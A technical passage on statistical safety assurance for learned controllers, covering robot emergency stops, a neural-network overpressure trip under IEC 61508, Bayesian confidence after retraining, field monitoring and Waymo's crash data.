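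That gap could account for most of the total failure rate. Suppose the robot has to stop once in every eight-hour shift and falls in one stop out of 1,000. It would then fall 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, about 20,000 times the combined PFH of detection and evaluation. To stay below the PL e limit, it would have to fall in fewer than one stop out of 1.25 million.

Ding and colleagues interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but even if they were a fair sample of independent demands, they would only show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails to stop stably on fewer than 22 per cent of demands.

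A stop can itself cause the fall, because the robot may lose its balance if it brakes too hard. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stop. It then has to keep balancing for as long as the stop lasts, whereas a machine without power stays still by itself. Closing a shutdown valve faster is nearly always better, but stopping the robot faster becomes more dangerous beyond a certain point.

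The stopping time also determines how far the light curtain must be from the robot. Ding and colleagues add up the delays of each stage and give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's own stop takes up to 1.0. That total uses the measured wireless delay of at most 39 milliseconds. If a message is lost, the watchdog may take up to 192 milliseconds to react, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.27 seconds. The standard adds an allowance for reaching through the curtain, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

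Ding and colleagues leave several measurements for later work, including how the stopping distance depends on walking speed, how often the curtain stops the robot needlessly, and how many lost messages the link can tolerate. They do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the whole cell. They mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before that becomes impossible, but point out that its output is a probability learned from data and does not provide a PFH.

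For now, they suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and the number of stops, and using physical protection against a fall. A company could also keep people far enough away that a falling robot cannot hit them. Contactors with a known PFH could then safely cut the power, but the robot could no longer work beside people.

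## Keeping an estimate valid after retraining and in service

The vessel's network handled 534 simulated overpressures without a failure, which supports a PFD below 0.0056 at 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to the weights, shutdown threshold and mix of overpressures used in the test. If engineers change the weights, they have a different system, which the test did not cover. The mix can also change while the network stays the same, for instance if the plant starts the vessel more often in winter.

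### What retraining does to the count

If engineers retrain the network, the count of failure-free demands goes back to zero, as it does after any fix. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, IEC 61508 likewise accepts experience in service only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They find this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The record from before retraining is still relevant, but it is hard to say how relevant.

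Their answer is to ask the team for one more number, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The rest is conservative Bayesian inference, as for a single network. Take the team that is 70 per cent confident, before any tests, that a network from its process has a PFD of at most 0.001. The old network passed 534 demands and the new one has passed n. The confidence that the new PFD is within 0.0056 is then at least G/(G + B), where

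G = (φ − 0.3) × 0.999⁵³⁴ × 0.999ⁿ

B = (1 − φ) × 0.9944ⁿ + (φ − 0.7) × 0.9944⁵³⁴ × 0.9944ⁿ

G covers the case where both networks are good. The first term of B covers a perfect old network replaced by a bad new one, and the second covers two bad networks. The formula holds when φ is at least 0.7.

| Confidence that the new network is no worse | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
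| Old record ignored | 455 |
| 80% | 561 |
| 90% | 387 |
| 95% | 247 |
| 99% | 31 |

The old record helps only if φ is above about 87 per cent. A longer record can increase the number of demands the new network must pass. If the old network had passed 5,000 demands and φ were 90 per cent, the new one would need to pass 1,334. A perfect old network is much more likely to pass 5,000 demands than one with a PFD of 0.001, and the team's stated assumptions don't rule out a bad successor to a perfect network. Salako and colleagues find the same effect in their examples. A team that considers this absurd has to state its reason and add it to the prior.

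The value of φ should come from how often similar changes have made a system worse. A team that has retrained 20 networks and made one of them worse can't claim a φ of 99 per cent.

Some changes justify a very high φ. If the engineers add a simple rule that also shuts the feed at 14 bar, and the rule cannot block the network's signal, the new trip can miss only demands that the old one also missed. The same is true if they keep the weights and lower the output at which the network shuts the feed. In both cases nearly all of the old count carries over, although there may be more needless shutdowns. Evidence can also carry over from a harsher environment to a milder one. If difficult kinds of overpressure made up a larger share of demands in the tests than they do in the plant, and each kind is otherwise the same in both, the PFD in service should be no higher than in the tests.

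### Building confidence from safe operation

A company can also start with a few vessels and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much confidence this record justifies. They ask how likely the system is to get through a limited amount of future operation without a mishap, rather than trying to show that its failure rate is below some very small number.

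The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The system then operates for a time T without a mishap. Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have survived that long. The probability of surviving a further k × T is

(P + (1 − P) × yᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) × y)

Nobody knows y, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer.

Suppose the network controls the pressure on ten vessels, each with a simple monitor that can override it. The company is 92 per cent confident that the monitor has no fault that would let a network error raise the pressure to 14 bar. Two years pass without such an event, which makes 20 vessel-years. For the next 100 vessel-years, k is 5 and the worst y is about 0.69. A monitor that faulty would survive all 120 vessel-years with a probability of 0.11, so

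(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) = 0.952

The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident about the next 100 vessel-years. That is ten years on ten vessels, or one year if it expands to 100 vessels. After that year it would have 120 vessel-years of experience, enough for another 600, or six years at the new size. If the company instead adds vessels at a steady rate from the start, it can always look ahead about 1.45 times as long as it has been operating.

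The table gives the prior confidence that Bishop and colleagues calculate for other cases.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

To predict over a period 100 times as long as its record, the company needs nearly all of its confidence at the start. That confidence can be badly misplaced. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a failure probability is 10⁻⁷, but thinks it could otherwise be 10⁻². The average is about 10⁻³, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent doubt, which safe operation gradually reduces.

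Like a count of test demands, the argument requires that the system is unchanged, that mishaps are independent, and that future demands resemble past ones. Independence is a fair approximation if mishaps are rare, but the company can learn little about winter from a summer of operation. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system had a fault.

Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to claim that a complex learned controller is free from faults, so their example relies on the monitor. They also allow a weaker claim, prior confidence that the failure probability is below some small limit, but the simple formula then holds only while a failure probability at that limit would add little risk over the period ahead. In their example, a test car covers 10,000 km a month and the limit is one accident in 100 million km. The formula remains a good approximation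 for about the first 100 vehicle-months, over which the chance of an accident at that limit would be 1 per cent. If the company retrains the network every few months, it has to start again each time unless it can show that the change did not make the network less safe.

### Watching the assumptions

A company can check much of this only if it logs every overpressure, including those the trip handled. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe such a log for a monitor in a self-driving car. Each entry gives the software version, the inputs, the driving conditions, the monitor's decision and the decision it should have made. The correct decision is harder to establish when the monitor intervened. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to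 reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, if the network shuts the vessel's feed at 12 bar, engineers would have to simulate the next minute from the logged readings to see whether the pressure would have reached 14 bar, which would make the event a real demand on the trip.

Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records software failures without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms, the resulting claim can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

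The log should also include near misses, since real misses will be rare. When the network is part of the trip, a real miss leaves the feed open and lets the pressure rise towards the rupture point of 20 bar. A near miss might be an overpressure that the trip stopped but that peaked above 16 bar, or one in which the network's output barely passed the shutdown threshold.

The company then compares the log with what it assumed, using limits that it chose before the first result came in. With 100 vessels and about ten overpressures a year, the limits might be these:

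| Assumption | Period | Limit | Chance of reaching the limit if the assumption is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 overpressures per vessel per year | One year | 16 or more | 4.9% |
| Slow cold starts are 0.4% of overpressures | 100 overpressures | 3 or more | 0.8% |
| The network's PFD is at most 0.0056 | First 10 overpressures | 1 missed | at most 5.5% |

If the network misses an overpressure, the engineers withdraw the claim, and the plant goes back to conventional trip logic until they have a new estimate. If there are too many overpressures, the PFD stays the same but the vessel needs a higher RRF. If there are too many slow cold starts, the engineers have to recalculate the PFD with the new shares. These checks detect large errors much sooner than small ones. But even a network with a PFD of 0.05, nine times the limit, would have only a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one of the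 first ten overpressures.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses learned perception while taxiing and must switch it off if the aircraft's position drifts too far. The indicator counts failures to switch it off, and the check passes with two or fewer in ten taxi operations. This is a weak test if each operation is one demand, since a switch-off function that fails on 30 per cent of demands would pass 38 per cent of the time. Usefully, the metric keeps its original definition even if the operator later relaxes the point at which the system must switch off, so that a gradual loosening in practice still appears in the figures.

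### What a proof test can check

According to *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, the failure probability of software stays constant over its service life. A proof test can therefore reduce the hardware's share of the trip's PFD but not the network's.

The test can still show that the trip is the same system the engineers assessed. Technicians can apply pressure to the transmitters, close the shutdown valve, and compare a checksum of the weights with that of the released version. They can also replay stored sensor readings on the plant's own processor and compare the outputs with those recorded at release. These checks would catch an old version loaded by mistake, a sensor scaled in the wrong units, or a processor that rounds differently.

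None of this can find an undiscovered wrong response, such as the cold-start flaw. If technicians replay the same 200 overpressures every year for ten years, they have tested 200 demands, not 2,000. Replaying new overpressures from the log does add to the count, because each one is a fresh demand on the current weights.

### Field experience under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

Both standards let a company use equipment that was not developed to their rules if it has a good enough record. IEC 61508 calls this "proven in use" and IEC 61511 calls it "prior use", which EEMUA's *Prior use* defines as enough verifiable experience from very similar applications. According to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* (2025), such a record can replace the design requirements that deal with systematic failures, but the company must still meet the limits on hardware architecture,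 calculate random hardware failures and follow the rules for what happens when the system detects a fault.

A proven-in-use claim requires demanding documentation. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum, which includes recorded device hours, failure data that separate safe from dangerous failures, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and a record of every firmware revision.

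Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains how the required hours are calculated. For SIL 2 at 95 per cent confidence, IEC 61508 requires 30 million hours without a failure, which is the usual factor of three divided by a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. For low-demand functions, the standard counts demands instead of hours, at one demand per 10,000 hours. The article gives the result as 30,000 demands, but the division gives 3,000, as does dividing three by a PFD of 0.001. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, requires only 70 per cent confidence, so about 12 million hours are enough for the same rate.

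IEC 61508 also lists field experience among the measures against faults during integration and validation. Borres (2026), in *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs*, gives two levels:

| | Operating time | Period | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 10,000 hours | 1 year | 10, in different applications |
| High effort | 10 million hours | 2 years | 10, in different applications |

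At both levels the equipment must have stayed "essentially unchanged" and shown no faults, or only unimportant ones.

A network that the company retrains every three months fails both. On 100 vessels, each version runs for about 219,000 hours, far more than the low level requires, but no version stays in service for a full year. Adding vessels would not shorten the minimum period. Even if the company froze the weights, 100 vessels would take more than 11 years to reach 10 million hours and 34 years to reach 30 million. Ten identical vessels would probably not count as ten different applications.

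The hours would also be weak evidence for the trip, because 10 million of them would include only about 114 overpressures. According to Analog Devices, such records are also weak because users tolerate software glitches without reporting them, redundancy can hide failures, and some of the devices sold may be in storage. The annex that contains these figures is being revised, and the new version is in its final vote. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* mentions new wording, explanations and examples, but not whether the numbers change.

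### Evidence from driverless cars

Automated cars provide by far the largest body of field data on learned controllers. The figures are crash rates per mile, so they resemble a PFH more than a PFD.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 275 million miles without a fatality. That is 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour, day and night, for 12.5 years, an illustration that Strigini (2021) repeats. Bishop and colleagues put the distance at 69 million miles, given 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

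Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now almost reached RAND's figure. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
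| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Peer-reviewed studies found similar reductions over shorter distances. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues. The first, at 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second, at 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction by crash type was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, that study found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury, or 90 per cent fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo took part in much of this research,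 but it publishes the underlying crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation.

#### Which harms the data can bound

Injury crashes are common enough to measure well. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on Waymo's rate is then 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

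Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so human drivers would have caused only three or four over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the limit would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. A single fatal crash would raise it to 1.7. Waymo considers the distance too short for a separate result on deaths and doesn't publish one.

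#### Software updates

All these figures combine many versions of the software. At RAND's 25 miles per hour, the 271.3 million miles are about 10.9 million hours, which would satisfy the "high effort" level in IEC 61508 if the software had not changed. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and notes that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but the result is weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

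Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added nearly 17 million a month in the first half of 2026. Suppose each release lasted a month. A release with no serious crashes would support an upper limit of 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. A release no better than a human driver would have three or four serious crashes. The pooled rate would then rise to about 0.024, still 89 per cent below the human rate, so the bad month would be hard to detect. For crashes causing any injury, a month is enough to show that a release is safer than human drivers. At Waymo's usual rate there would be about 11 such crashes, which gives an upper limit of 1.1 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 3.77.

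Waymo evaluates each new version separately before deployment. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works, not to approve the release. This is close to Salako's approach, in which miles driven by earlier versions count as evidence only with an argument that the new version is no worse.

#### New areas

The same problem arises when the service moves to another city. The table uses the number of serious crashes implied by Waymo's rates and percentages, and adds the upper limit that each city's own miles support.

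| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles (95%) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists Atlanta with a 100 per cent reduction, but it has driven too few miles there to rule out a rate above the human one. The claim that Atlanta's rate is lower therefore depends on data from the other four cities and on the assumption that Atlanta's streets are no harder for the software. That assumption seems plausible, since Atlanta's rate of injury crashes, 0.81 per million miles, is within the range of the other cities.

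The assumption gets weaker as conditions differ more. None of the five areas has much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far. Outside analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The crash record also reflects the help of remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations. If Waymo gave each of them many more cars to look after, the old crash rates might no longer apply, even with the same software on the same streets.
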